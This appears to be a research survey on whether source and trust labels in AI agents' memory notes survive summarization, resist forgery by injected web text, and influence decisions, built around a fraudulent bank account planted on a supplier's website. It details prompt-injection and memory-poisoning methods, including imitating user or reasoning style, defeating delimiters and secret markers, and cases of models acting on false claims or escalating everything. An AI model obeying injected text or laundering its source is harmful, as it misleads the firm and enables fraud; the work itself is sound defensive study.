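An assistant that forgets account 4471 has to look the number up again or ask someone, but one that remembers the number without its source may pay the thief. Among the claims that survived, 32% of those with the label in a field had lost it, compared with 61% of those with the label in parentheses. Fields cut the loss roughly in half, but a payment gate still couldn't rely on a label that goes missing from about a third of the surviving notes.

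These word limits are very tight. Twelve words for eight notes leaves one and a half words per note, so the agent has to leave something out. In earlier tests with looser limits, the difference between the two forms was small. An agent with a thousand words for its summary should lose fewer labels than these tables show, although Kwon didn't measure that.

The fields differ from the parenthesis in several ways, so Kwon ran an ablation, a set of tests that each change one feature. The table shows the effect in percentage points, with the Norbury note as an example.

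| Change | Resulting label | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add unrelated text after the parenthesis | (per Norbury's website; unconfirmed). Filed with the rest. | +0.8 | −10.3 |
| Replace the parenthesis with separate lines | from Norbury's website / unconfirmed | +6.1 | +2.5 |
| Add field names to those lines | SOURCE: Norbury's website / CERTAINTY: unconfirmed | +9.7 | +12.8 |
| Remove the brackets from the parenthesis | Per Norbury's website; unconfirmed. | +6.7 | +12.8 |
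| Expand that into full sentences | This came from Norbury's website. It is unconfirmed. | +12.5 | +0.6 |

Field names helped on both Haiku and Sonnet. Extra length helped on neither model and appeared to hurt on Sonnet, but that harm may not be real, because the effect reversed when Kwon scored the same notes with the FACTWASH word lists. Full sentences made a large difference on Haiku and almost none on Sonnet, so a developer who tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong general rule.

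Kwon found no clear difference overall between labeled fields and full sentences, so a model can write its annotations in ordinary prose without an obvious disadvantage, as long as it states the source outside parentheses. The assistant's original note about Norbury put the whole source annotation in parentheses, which was the weaker choice.

Fields are easier for software to check, because a program can detect an empty SOURCE field without recognizing every way to name a source. It generally can't tell whether the field is right, so "CERTAINTY: asserted" on a rumor could pass the check. Miao and colleagues raise the related objection that a model may invent a value for a fixed field when the source doesn't provide one.

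Fields did worst when sources disagreed. In one of Kwon's examples, the sales team said the Helsinki office owned a client relationship, while the account plan listed Berlin as the owner. The single SOURCE field had to hold both versions, which turned it back into the kind of crowded phrase that compression tends to remove. For the seven such claims, fields had a smaller advantage on Haiku and almost none on Sonnet.

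The Norbury case is a conflict of this kind, since the website gives one account number and the old invoices give another. A better format might have a separate source field for each account number. Kwon suggests allowing several attributions but hasn't tested the idea. CAMS, the claim-anchored summarizer, already stores conflicting claims separately and links them, but in a table that code maintains, not in a note that a model keeps rewriting.

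Repairing a note may not help either. In a pilot with ten sessions, software detected missing hedges in eight notes and asked the model to restore them. None of the repairs changed the final result. The model put the warnings back in parentheses, and the next compression removed them. In a few notes, the model happened to restore the warning as a labeled line, and those notes did better, which led Kwon to run the larger experiment.

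### Citations after a longer summary

Compression doesn't always make source information less accurate. *REMORY* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.8 27B on 92 questions about long collections of documents. The model had to report relevant findings and cite the documents they came from, using the full text, a summary, or a summary with additional memory.

| What the model could read | Average length in tokens | Findings covered | Citation accuracy (F1) |
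|---|---|---|---|
| Full documents | 96,872 | 72.5 | 56.6 |
| Summary | 1,393 | 67.6 | 57.0 |
| Summary with learned memory | 5,024 | 68.0 | 61.0 |

The summary was less than 2% as long as the documents, yet citation accuracy barely changed. One reason may be that a summary of nearly 1,400 tokens has room for sources, while Kwon's models had 12 or 25 words for eight notes. Citation accuracy also covers only the findings that appeared in the answer, so a source that disappears together with its finding doesn't lower the score. And the model's citations weren't very accurate even when it could see every document.

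The learned memory is a set of number sequences that a separate neural network generates from the full history and places after the summary. It raised citation accuracy by about four points, while adding the same amount of ordinary text made no difference. This suggests that some source information can survive in a form other than words, but an employee can't read these numbers and a payment gate can't check them. They might help the model write a better annotation, but that annotation would be subject to the same risks as any other text.

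A citation can also survive while pointing to the wrong kind of source. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes citations that lead to a compressed text that doesn't link to the original passage. It uses the term "attribution laundering" for treating agreement with the compressed text as proof that the original supports a claim. If the assistant cites "supplier notes, March 5" for account 4471, the notes do contain the number, but an employee who checks them won't learn that it came from a website.

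Training may reduce these losses. In *sui-1*, Droste, Harries and colleagues (2026) trained a 24-billion-parameter model on more than 22,000 examples to write summaries that cite the source sentence for each claim. They report that it beat open models with three times as many parameters. However, they ran the evaluation themselves, and they tested summaries of documents, not notes that an agent rewrites many times.

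### What happens after several rewrites

An agent that runs for weeks will summarize its own summaries. If each rewrite loses the same share of source labels, a label with a 95% chance of surviving one rewrite has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten. But the risk may drop after the first rewrite, because a label that survives it may be in a form that later rewrites keep.

In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) had frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Zhipu summarize conversations over five successive rewrites. Each conversation contained a false approval in a tool's output. The models used summarizing prompts from three coding agents, with 18 chains of summaries for each prompt. After each rewrite, Dabirsiaghi recorded how often the summary still contained the approval and how often it still showed the approval's origin.

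| Summarizing prompt | Claim still present | Origin still shown, rewrites 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| pi | 72% each time | 0% each time |
| Gemini CLI | 94% each time | 22%, 17%, 28%, 11%, 11% |
| Codex | 89% each time | 0% each time |

Most of the damage occurred in the first rewrite. After that, the wording of the summaries kept changing, but the claim neither disappeared nor grew systematically stronger. This differs from the gradual weakening that Ouyang and Hou scripted for MemLineage. If the measured pattern is typical, a firm should focus most of its effort on the first note made from a web page.

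The experiment is a poor guide to ordinary notes for two reasons. The false approval imitated a message from the user, so the results mix accidental loss with forgery. The test also converted every conversation to plain text before the model summarized it, whereas the real Gemini CLI and Codex keep each message's role in a separate field. A further test used four programs that also keep roles separate. None of their summaries presented the approval as the user's own, although they often mentioned it as something the agent had read. Here a label that the runtime kept outside the text helped the model summarize more accurately.

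### When consolidation code drops the label

System labels can also disappear during consolidation. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at IBM, in software used in its CUGA agent and watsonx Orchestrate platform. The software has a model write short lessons from an agent's past work, such as how to page through a list of results. It then merges similar lessons into guidelines and records how many lessons support each one.

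An earlier version of the merging code built each new record from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped any other fields a lesson had. The dropped fields included the number of supporting lessons, which a later stage needed to choose guidelines, and a tag showing how the software had generated each lesson, which another team relied on. A separate bug, first found by an automated code reviewer, counted some lessons twice when the model repeated a number in its output.

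None of these fields was a trust label, but the same code would have dropped one too. If the Norbury note lost its label this way, a gate with fail-safe defaults would block the payment, and someone might notice the fault. A gate that treats unlabeled notes as trusted would let the payment through.

Jayaram and colleagues fixed the problem by making the software require that the guidelines' support counts add up to the number of original lessons. In one case, 290 lessons became 191 guidelines, so the counts had to add up to 290. If the model leaves a lesson out of the merge, the code carries it over unchanged. An automatic test checks that later code changes don't break the rule. A similar test for trust labels would merge notes with known labels and confirm that no result was more trusted than its least trusted input.

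This kind of failure can affect every note at once, but it is repeatable, so developers can find it with a simple test and fix it permanently. When a model drops labels, it drops them from only some notes. Developers can measure how often this happens and reduce it with a better prompt or format, but they can't guarantee that the next rewrite will keep the label.

*Remembering Through Change* (2026) proves by induction that the sources recorded in its memory system remain recoverable as the memory grows and changes. Each stored state cites facts by an identifier, and each identifier leads to a record in an archive. The proof requires every addition or replacement to use valid identifiers and the archive to keep the records. It doesn't require the summary text to be accurate. IBM's faulty code would have broken the conditions for such a proof because it removed fields during a merge.

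### The missing experiment

Two of the main studies, *FACTWASH* and *Explicit, Not Longer*, are preprints by the same author, Kwon. The second uses software from the first as one of its checks, so a flaw in that software could affect both. Kwon reports many of the problems. With the first ten claims, the advantage of fields was only 3.7 points and could have been chance, and the paper lists nine claims that Kwon later withdrew. Someone else still needs to repeat the work with their own claims and labels.

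No published study seems to have tracked ordinary trust tags or source identifiers through repeated summaries by 2026 frontier models when no attack is involved. Existing tests cover only parts of this. Hu used a real trust tag, but with small models and at most two consecutive rewrites. Dabirsiaghi used frontier models and five rewrites, but planted a false approval. The multilingual study used rolling summaries, but they contained gender and family relationships rather than source labels. Kwon's test of fields covered a single compression by two older Claude models.

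A better experiment would start with notes from honest web pages, emails, tool results and user messages, including some that conflict. Researchers would prepare three versions of each note, with the source in parentheses, in a full sentence or in a labeled field, and have the runtime separately record its inputs. Current models from several companies would then rewrite the notes ten times, using summarizing prompts from real products and both generous and tight word limits.

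After each rewrite, people with no stake in the result would record whether each claim had the right source, had the wrong source, had no source, or had disappeared. By the standard sample-size calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between survival rates of 95% and 90% requires about 430 notes in each form.

The runtime's record should survive every rewrite, and any loss would indicate a bug. But its list of inputs may not show which source supports which claim, so the reviewers should also check whether an employee could use each record to trace account 4471 to Norbury's website and the Friday deliveries to the driver's email. This would measure, on the same set of notes, how often model-written labels disappear and how often system labels are too coarse to be useful.

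## Whether injected text can forge or remove a label

Ordinary rewriting loses labels by accident, but a thief who controls Norbury's website can also try to change them on purpose. The thief wants the assistant to treat account 4471 as something an employee said, or at least to lose the record that it came from a website. To do this, the thief can copy the markers that the runtime puts around outside text, write in the style of a trusted source, or hope that a summary drops the source and keeps the request.

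### Copying the markers

When a runtime puts a web page into a prompt, it can place a marker before and after the page and tell the model not to follow any instructions between the markers. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) calls this delimiting and tests it on 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. GPT-3.5 followed the instruction about 60% of the time with no defense and about half as often with the markers.

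Such a marker is ordinary text, so a web page can contain a copy of the closing marker. The rest of the page can then look as if it lies outside the marked region. Hines and colleagues assume that attackers may know the whole system prompt, so they advise against relying on delimiters.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to a weakness in early telephone networks, which carried control tones on the same line as callers' voices. People who could imitate the tones made free long-distance calls, and the paper says one of them used a toy whistle from a cereal box that produced the right frequency. Phone companies later moved the control signals to a separate channel. A system label that only a gate reads also has its own channel, but a source annotation or any marker that the runtime adds to the prompt shares a channel with the attacker's text, because the model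 has only one input.

### Making markers harder to copy

StruQ uses reserved tokens, vocabulary entries that the system keeps for its own markers, to prevent injected text from copying those markers exactly. Before outside data reaches the model, code deletes any text that would become one of these tokens. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one marker could join the text on either side into another.

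Chen and colleagues also trained the model to ignore instructions in the data. They left at least half of the training examples unchanged and added stray instructions to others, sometimes after imitation markers. The correct answer always followed the developer's instruction. They then tested two open models with 7 billion parameters each on 208 tasks:

| Attack success rate | Llama, no defense | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, no defense | Mistral, StruQ |
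|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of the markers | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Slightly altered copies | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| Text tailored to the task by another language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Text optimized using the model's internal calculations | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The filter and the training stopped almost all attacks that copied the markers and barely changed the quality of ordinary answers. The tailored attacks in the last two rows, which don't need a copied marker, succeeded much more often.

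Hines and colleagues also tried marking every word of the untrusted text by replacing each space with a special character. An attacker who copies the closing marker gains little, because the words after it still carry the special character. On a summarizing task, the marking lowered the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 from about 50% to 3%. On a question-answering task, 8% of attacks still worked on GPT-3.5 and 1% on GPT-4. Text without spaces would escape the marking, so they suggest inserting the character at random positions instead.

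A third version encodes the whole document in a standard scheme that the model can read. On GPT-3.5, this reduced the attack success rate to between 0% and 1.8%, but it also made the model worse at its ordinary tasks. GPT-4 did well on most of those tasks with encoded text.

It is less clear that these techniques teach the model where a text came from. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar defense that inserted a warning token into emails every eight characters. Tests showed that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected instruction. If marking every word works the same way, an attack that stays readable when broken up could still succeed.

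The remaining countermeasure is a random marker that the runtime changes with every request. With *N* possible characters and a marker *k* characters long,

chance of guessing the marker = 1 / *N*^*k*

A five-character marker drawn from a set of 30 characters has 24.3 million possible values. An attacker who planted guesses on 1,000 web pages would have about a 0.004% chance that any of them was right. Learning an old marker doesn't help, because the runtime is unlikely to use it again.

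### Attacks that adapt to the defense

Hines and colleagues tested spotlighting against attacks written in advance. A real attacker can see what fails and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses against attacks that adapt in this way. In their automated attacks, a program proposes text, scores how well it works, keeps the most promising versions and revises them. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand.

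On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded against spotlighting as little as 1% of the time. The automated search raised the success rate to over 95%, and the contestants found 265 successful attacks. Against StruQ, the automated attacker succeeded in every case tested, mostly with text written to look like system instructions. StruQ's filter removes the reserved tokens, so these imitations worked without them.

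Nasr and colleagues describe spotlighting as a defense that uses delimiters, which is the version Hines and colleagues had advised against. They don't report separate results for marking every word or for random markers, so the 95% result can't be applied directly to either.

Results on other defenses that use secrets are still discouraging for random markers. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the outside text, and treats the text as safe if the model succeeds. Without learning the key, attackers found text that let the model repeat it and then redirected the model to a different task, with over 80% accuracy. Similarly, an attacker couldn't forge an unguessable marker, but the model might still obey outside text that the runtime had marked correctly.

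### Text that sounds like the user

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer a possible reason in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, an ICML paper. They measured who a model internally treats as the source of a passage and compared this with the role tag the runtime had assigned.

As a model reads, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier that reads these numbers. Ye and colleagues trained theirs on 250 passages of neutral web text for each model. They wrapped every passage in five different role tags: system, user, the model's own reasoning, the model's answer and tool output. Because the words were identical in all five versions, the probe could learn only what the tag had changed. For a hidden state *h*, it gives each role *r* a probability:

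*P*(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ)

The probe learns the numbers *w* and *b* for each role, and the sum runs over all roles. Ye and colleagues call a token's probability for the user role its "Userness".

They then put the human-written messages from 200 real conversations in either user tags or tool tags. If the model relied on the tag, Userness would fall to about zero inside tool tags.

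| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Probability of tool output in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the tag made little difference. In a separate conversation about gardening, the probe gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the tags were correct, 83% when there were no tags, and 85% when user tags surrounded the whole conversation. A page on Norbury's website that read like an employee's message could therefore look to the model much like one, even though the runtime had correctly tagged it as tool output.

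Ye and colleagues next tested whether this confusion predicts successful attacks. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-20b to summarize Wikipedia pages that contained a hidden command to send a file of secrets to an outside server. They kept the command fixed but surrounded it with 212 different framings. Some labeled the text as coming from the user, some labeled it as tool output, and some gave no source. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

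Framings that claimed to come from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Even in a regression that controlled for the role each framing declared, a rise of 10 percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. The framings could also have differed in persuasiveness, and the experiment used only one model and one command.

Another experiment gives better evidence that style causes the confusion. Ye and colleagues took requests that a model should refuse and added text written in the style of the model's own reasoning. Six OpenAI models almost always refused the requests without this text, but adding it succeeded about 60% of the time on average. When another model rewrote the added text in plainer language but kept its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the probe gave the imitation a 79% probability of being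 the model's reasoning, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning. The rewriting may have changed more than style, but the argument alone was not enough to keep the success rate high.

A text's position matters too. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the context scored close to 100% as system text, while a correctly tagged system prompt that began at the hundredth token scored about 5%. An assistant that loads its notes at the top of every session may therefore give them more authority than their tags do.

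### When a correct tag isn't enough

In all of these experiments on tool output, the runtime wrote the correct tag and the attacker could not change it. But the tag works only if the model follows it, and if the model judges text by its style instead, the attacker can control how the text is treated. A system-written tag is therefore not much safer than a source annotation if enforcement depends on the model. A gate that compares a stored trust level with the level a payment requires avoids this problem because style doesn't affect the comparison.

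A plain-language annotation such as "From a notice on Norbury's website" states a text's source, as the framings in the Wikipedia test did. Framings that described the command as tool output generally had low Userness, so an honest annotation may help the model recognize outside text. But a false statement on the website works the same way. The model then has two claims about the source in its context and no secure way to tell which one came from the runtime or an earlier honest note.

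Ye and colleagues suggest using the mismatch as an alarm. The runtime assigns the tags, so it could stop when a probe classifies tool output as a user's message. They haven't tested this, and it would require access to the model's hidden states, which a firm that rents a closed model usually doesn't have. Attackers might also learn to fool the probe. An automated search by Nasr and colleagues got past three of four detectors of injected text over 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

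These four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. Better training could make the largest current models pay more attention to tags. A drop in successful attacks wouldn't be enough to show this, since a model can also learn to recognize common attacks without getting better at identifying who wrote a text.

### Dropping the source and keeping the request

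A thief can also benefit from a summary that omits the source. If the website asks customers to update their payment records, the assistant may store "Update Norbury's payment details to the account ending 4471" as a task. In the next session, the assistant finds a request with no sign that an outsider wrote it. The thief doesn't have to copy a marker or imitate anyone, because consolidation often drops sources. In Dabirsiaghi's tests, most summaries kept a planted approval but dropped its origin.

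Summaries sometimes drop the request too. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang and Zhang (2026) put a unique code, or canary, into each injected instruction and tracked how far it traveled. In their main test of summaries, one agent read a web page containing an instruction and wrote a summary to memory. A second agent then read the summary and sent a report. They counted the attack as successful if the code appeared in an outgoing message.

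| Model used for both agents | Code reached the stored summary |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 20 runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 runs |
| GPT-5-mini | 3 of 20 runs |
| GPT-4o-mini | every run |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | every run |

The two Claude models summarized the page but left out the injected instruction. In all 12 runs with PDF files, they also left out the hidden instructions. With GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, every web-page injection reached an outgoing message. A firm could therefore reduce its risk by choosing which model writes its notes. Wang and Zhang didn't establish why the models differed.

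This protection may not extend to reading notes. In a small pilot, GPT-4o-mini wrote a poisoned summary and Claude Haiku 4.5 read it, and the attack succeeded in two of three runs. The true rate could be from 21% to 94%, so the result only suggests that a model can reject an instruction on a web page and accept it from another model's notes. DeepSeek did the reverse in larger tests, following none of 24 instructions planted in its memory and all eight that arrived in fresh tool results.

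The attacks were also easy to recognize, because the instructions were explicit and nobody adapted them to get past the summarizer. A summary that paraphrased an instruction could drop the code but keep the request, and this method would count that as a successful defense. False facts are a separate problem, because a good summarizer has reason to keep a claim like "Norbury has a new account ending in 4471", which is the most important one on the page for a customer. Leaving out an instruction to mark the account as confirmed would help, but the note would still mislead a reader if it didn't say that the claim came from the website.

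### Why a secret marker doesn't protect a later note

A random marker protects text on its way into the model because the runtime chooses the marker after the thief has edited the website. The thief has to guess the marker, and with 24.3 million possibilities, the guess will almost certainly be wrong.

Suppose the model writes the notes, and its prompt contains a secret marker that it must put next to each fact an employee has confirmed. By the time the model starts writing, it has read the marker, its meaning and the thief's text. If that text gets the model to treat account 4471 as a confirmed fact, the model will add the marker itself, so the thief doesn't need to know it. Attackers defeated FATH's secret answer tags in this way.

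The risk then depends on how often the thief's text can get the model to misplace the marker, not on the number of possible markers. If that happened in only 1% of attempts, it would still be 243,000 times as likely as a correct guess. A longer marker would make guessing even harder but would not change the 1%.

A cryptographic signature has the same limit if the runtime signs whatever the model writes, as MemLineage's signature-only tests showed.

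The runtime could instead keep the marker out of the model's context and attach it after the model has finished. The thief's text then can't make the model misplace the marker, because the model never handles it. But the runtime can record only which texts the model read, so this is a system label with ordinary label propagation, and it is just as coarse.

A firm could get somewhat finer labels by summarizing each source separately. One model call would read only the website, another would read only the driver's email, and code would label each result before combining them. No call could attach the email's label to the website's text. This method takes more calls, and it doesn't work for conclusions that require reading both sources together.

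### Label failures in deployed products

*When AI Remembers Too Much*, from the Unit 42 research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrates a memory attack on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. The attacker tricks a user who has agent memory turned on into having the agent open a malicious web page. The page manipulates the step that summarizes the session, which puts the attacker's instructions into the agent's long-term memory. In later sessions, the service adds those instructions to the prompts that direct the agent's work.

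The summary changes the injected text's apparent source from a web page to the agent's own memory. Unit 42 presents this as a proof of concept, not an attack on real customers. Security researchers have also demonstrated lasting attacks through the memories of ChatGPT and Gemini.

OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own computers, puts markers and a warning around external content before passing it to the model. The security firm Mint Security calls this its primary defense against injections from outside. Several advisories from 2026 describe faults in OpenClaw's labeling, but none of these required anyone to copy the markers. OpenClaw's own code gave untrusted text a trusted label:

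- In GitLab's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026), output from background tasks could enter the prompt as a trusted "System:" event and inject instructions into later turns.
- In OSV's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026), a message that woke the assistant could reach the same trusted channel. The sender had to log in first, but OpenClaw should still have treated the text as untrusted.
- In Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-42633 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026), a request from outside could trigger a scheduled task whose output then lost its untrusted label. The database later withdrew this entry as a duplicate of another advisory.

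These are failures of system labels. The proof that labels survive rewriting assumes that the runtime labels each text correctly at the start, and here it didn't. A strict gate would have made the same mistake if it had relied on those labels. The advisories describe vulnerabilities, which doesn't mean that anyone exploited them.

A runtime fault is easier to repair than a model's tendency to rely on style. OSV's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026) rates the background-task fault as high severity and lists version 2026.4.8 as fixed. The developers also checked the fix with tests designed to catch the fault if it returns. The attack in the Bedrock demonstration has no comparable patch if the summarizing model has to read the attacker's page and decide what belongs in memory.

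### A test for forged source annotations

No published study seems to have measured how often a determined attacker can forge the source annotation in an agent's notes. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers enough time and feedback, but those attackers were trying to make the model take an action or give a forbidden answer, not write a false source. Wang and Zhang traced text into stored notes, but they used fixed attacks. A decisive test would trace text into stored notes while giving attackers as much time and feedback as Nasr and colleagues did.

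The researchers would give an agent a mixture of trusted and untrusted texts and ask it to write notes with a source for each claim. The attacker would control one untrusted text and know the agent's instructions, the annotation format and the summarizing prompt. After each attempt, the attacker would see the note and could revise the text. An automated search would make thousands of attempts per model. Skilled people would also compete for prizes, because contestants in the study by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in cases where an automated search had failed. On one set of tasks in that study, the contestants together succeeded in every case, while the search succeeded in 69%.

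Reviewers who didn't know which defense the agent used would compare each note with the runtime's log of what the model had read. They would count a label as forged if the attacker's claim appeared in the note under a trusted source, and as stripped if the claim appeared with no source. They would judge the note's meaning instead of searching for a code, so a paraphrase couldn't hide a successful attack. Some attacks should contain a false claim, such as a notice of a new bank account, but no instruction. The count should cover only the notes, because whether a later agent acts on them is a separate question.

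The same attackers should face several set-ups:

- plain annotations
- annotations with a random marker
- annotations that must include a word-for-word quotation, which code looks up in the named source
- separate summaries of each source, which code labels

Honest texts should go through every set-up as well. A model that labels everything "unconfirmed" would resist forgery, but its labels would be useless.

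If attackers could reliably forge labels on current models with a few hundred attempts, a payment gate shouldn't read annotations at all, even if they are useful to a human reader. If the attacks failed, the result would be harder to interpret. With no successes in 300 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, and a new kind of attack might do much better than the ones tested. Nasr and colleagues note that failing to break a defense in any such evaluation doesn't prove that it is secure.

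## Whether models act on the labels they read

On March 9 the assistant may read the Norbury note with its full label, including "Nobody at the firm has confirmed it", and still pay $8,200 into account 4471. If the model makes the decision, a label that survived every rewrite and attack helps only if the model acts on it. To test whether models do this, several experiments in 2026 kept a claim the same and changed its wording or label.

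### One false claim in seven wordings

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, built an agent that controls access to a company's systems. For each request, it compares the requester's clearance (viewer, editor, admin or owner) with the clearance required, then grants the request, denies it or escalates it to a human. Alice is a viewer, but the agent's memory contains a false claim that she is an admin. The table shows how often five models gave Alice access she shouldn't have had. Each cell covers 72 decisions.

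| Wording of the false claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Confident, from a user ("a user states") | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Confident, from a forged "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
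| "Rumor has it Alice is an admin" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Tentative, from a user ("a user thinks") | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Naming a source for a confident claim made almost no difference to whether models acted on it. The main exception was Haiku, which granted less access when the claim came from a user. Most hedged claims led to few or no wrong grants, but GPT-4o-mini, Qwen and Llama often acted on claims hedged with "probably", and GPT-4o-mini also acted on a rumor.

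If an agent believed the claim, it granted whatever an admin may do and refused only owner-level requests, so the mix of requests determined the repeated 81%. The matching cells show that the models made the same choice, but not that they trusted the claim equally.

A second agent approved expenses against a remembered budget that was too high. On every model, it wrongly approved 38% of requests, whether the budget had no source, came from a user or came from a forged authority. Hedges worked less well here. GPT-4o-mini still wrongly approved 38% when the memory described the budget as "probably" right, a rumor or a user's guess, and it stopped making these errors only when the memory described the budget as never reconciled. Sonnet wrongly approved 33% when the hedge was "probably".

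The word "reportedly" had especially little effect. Four of the five models granted access as often when someone was "reportedly" an admin as when the claim was stated flatly. In the reasons they gave, GPT-4o-mini and Llama ignored the hedge in all 19 of their grants. Sonnet mentioned the doubt in 18 of 19 and granted access anyway, so an agent can describe a label correctly and still not act on it. Stronger models may do better. Across three hearsay wordings, Kwon found that GPT-5.4 wrongly granted access in only 5% of cases, although the smaller GPT-5.4-mini did so in 41%.

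*The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) found that models of every size tested relied more on an outdated note when the label marking the text as notes was removed. Attributing the note to an official-sounding source had little effect on how much they relied on it.

### An "unverified" tag and an instruction to distrust

A developer might add a warning to every doubtful memory. Kwon compared two kinds of warning. The passive tag described the memory as recorded earlier and never verified. The distrust instruction called the memory unreliable and told the agent to escalate any decision that depended on it. In a separate test, the agent's memory of Alice's clearance was correct, so an agent that escalated refused to make a decision it could have made.

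| Model | Wrong grants, no warning | Wrong grants, passive tag | Wrong grants, distrust | Needless escalations, passive tag | Needless escalations, distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 0% | 42% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 0% | 74% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 0% | 19% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 77% | 0% | 14% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

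The passive tag made the Claude models more cautious about both false and correct memories. It did not reduce wrong grants on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen. The distrust instruction stopped all of these wrong grants, but only because the agent escalated every request. In the budget task, the instruction also worked on four models, but Llama still made wrong decisions 6% of the time.

Kwon calls this abdication, but a strict payment gate behaves the same way. If the firm's policy is to have a person check unconfirmed accounts, escalating is the correct response. The experiment doesn't show whether a model can apply such a rule selectively, because each run with the distrust instruction flagged the only memory that mattered. A working assistant would have to use Harlow's confirmed account and hold back Norbury's unconfirmed one in the same session.

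It is also unclear why the passive tag did so badly when "recorded but never verified" did so well in the first table. Kwon argues that models ignore a warning attached to a confident statement but notice doubt expressed in the statement itself. That may be right, but the wordings were similar. In the budget task, GPT-4o-mini made wrong decisions 66% of the time with a tag saying the figure "was never reconciled", but made none in the other test when the memory was described in similar terms. A firm would have to test its exact label on its own model.

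### A second source

The agent did much better when it had something to check the memory against. Kwon gave it a company directory that correctly listed Alice as a viewer. In the system prompt, Kwon described the directory as authoritative and told the agent to verify the memory against it. Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and Llama then each made all 30 decisions correctly and escalated none.

The agent also followed the directory when the memory had no warning, so having a second source seems to have mattered more than being told to distrust the memory. But the directory was always right, and an old Norbury invoice might be wrong.

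This result also limits the claim that models ignore sources. When a developer named one source as authoritative and it contradicted the memory, the models followed the source. They did badly when they had only the memory.

### What memory products do to the wording

In another test, a user told the assistant, "Alice was promoted to admin last week, so her clearance is admin now." The memory products mem0 and LangMem rewrote this as a standalone fact in all ten runs, so Kwon gives each a laundering rate of 100%. A third system stored the message word for word and had a rate of 0%.

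The verbatim system scored 0% because it always kept the speaker tag "user:", and a memory counted as laundered only if it stated Alice's clearance without any word of attribution. Kwon describes the original remark as hedged, but neither it nor the four other phrasings tested on the two products contain a word like "probably". The test therefore shows that the products dropped the speaker and the casual tone, but it is weaker evidence of whether they drop stated doubts.

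In a smaller test with real hedges, Zep, a memory service that stores facts as a network of links, recorded "rumor has it" claims as fact for 11 of 12 people and dropped an attribution for all 12. It never recorded a "probably" claim as fact.

With no warning added, verbatim storage helped only Sonnet, which made no wrong grants. The other four models granted as much access as they did from mem0's version. Adding an "unverified" tag reduced wrong grants to an average of 17% with verbatim storage, compared with 38% for mem0 and 37% for LangMem. Qwen's rate with verbatim storage stayed at 72% despite the tag.

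The scenarios are all constructed, so the rates don't show how often agents make such mistakes in real work. The main tests ran at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model's answers nearly repeatable. A rerun of the seven wordings on three models at a higher temperature still showed the gap between confident and hedged claims. The five main models are older than today's leading ones. The attacker could write only one memory and couldn't adapt to the warnings.

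### Changing only the source

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested a situation closer to the directory experiment. They gave agents trusted evidence for the right action and a policy stating which sources could decide it. They then added one more statement, marking it either as a trusted current record or as untrusted external text without changing its wording. In one task, the right action was to exchange an item, but the added statement called for canceling the order.

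The experiment used 450 tasks and checked three choices in each: the tool and two of its arguments. Across five open models, changing a statement's source marker changed 5.4% of choices when the statement conflicted with the right action and 1.7% when it supported that action. For conflicting statements, changing the marker from trusted to untrusted turned 4.0% of choices from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong. The scoring always counts the original action as right, although a trusted new record could legitimately change which action is right.

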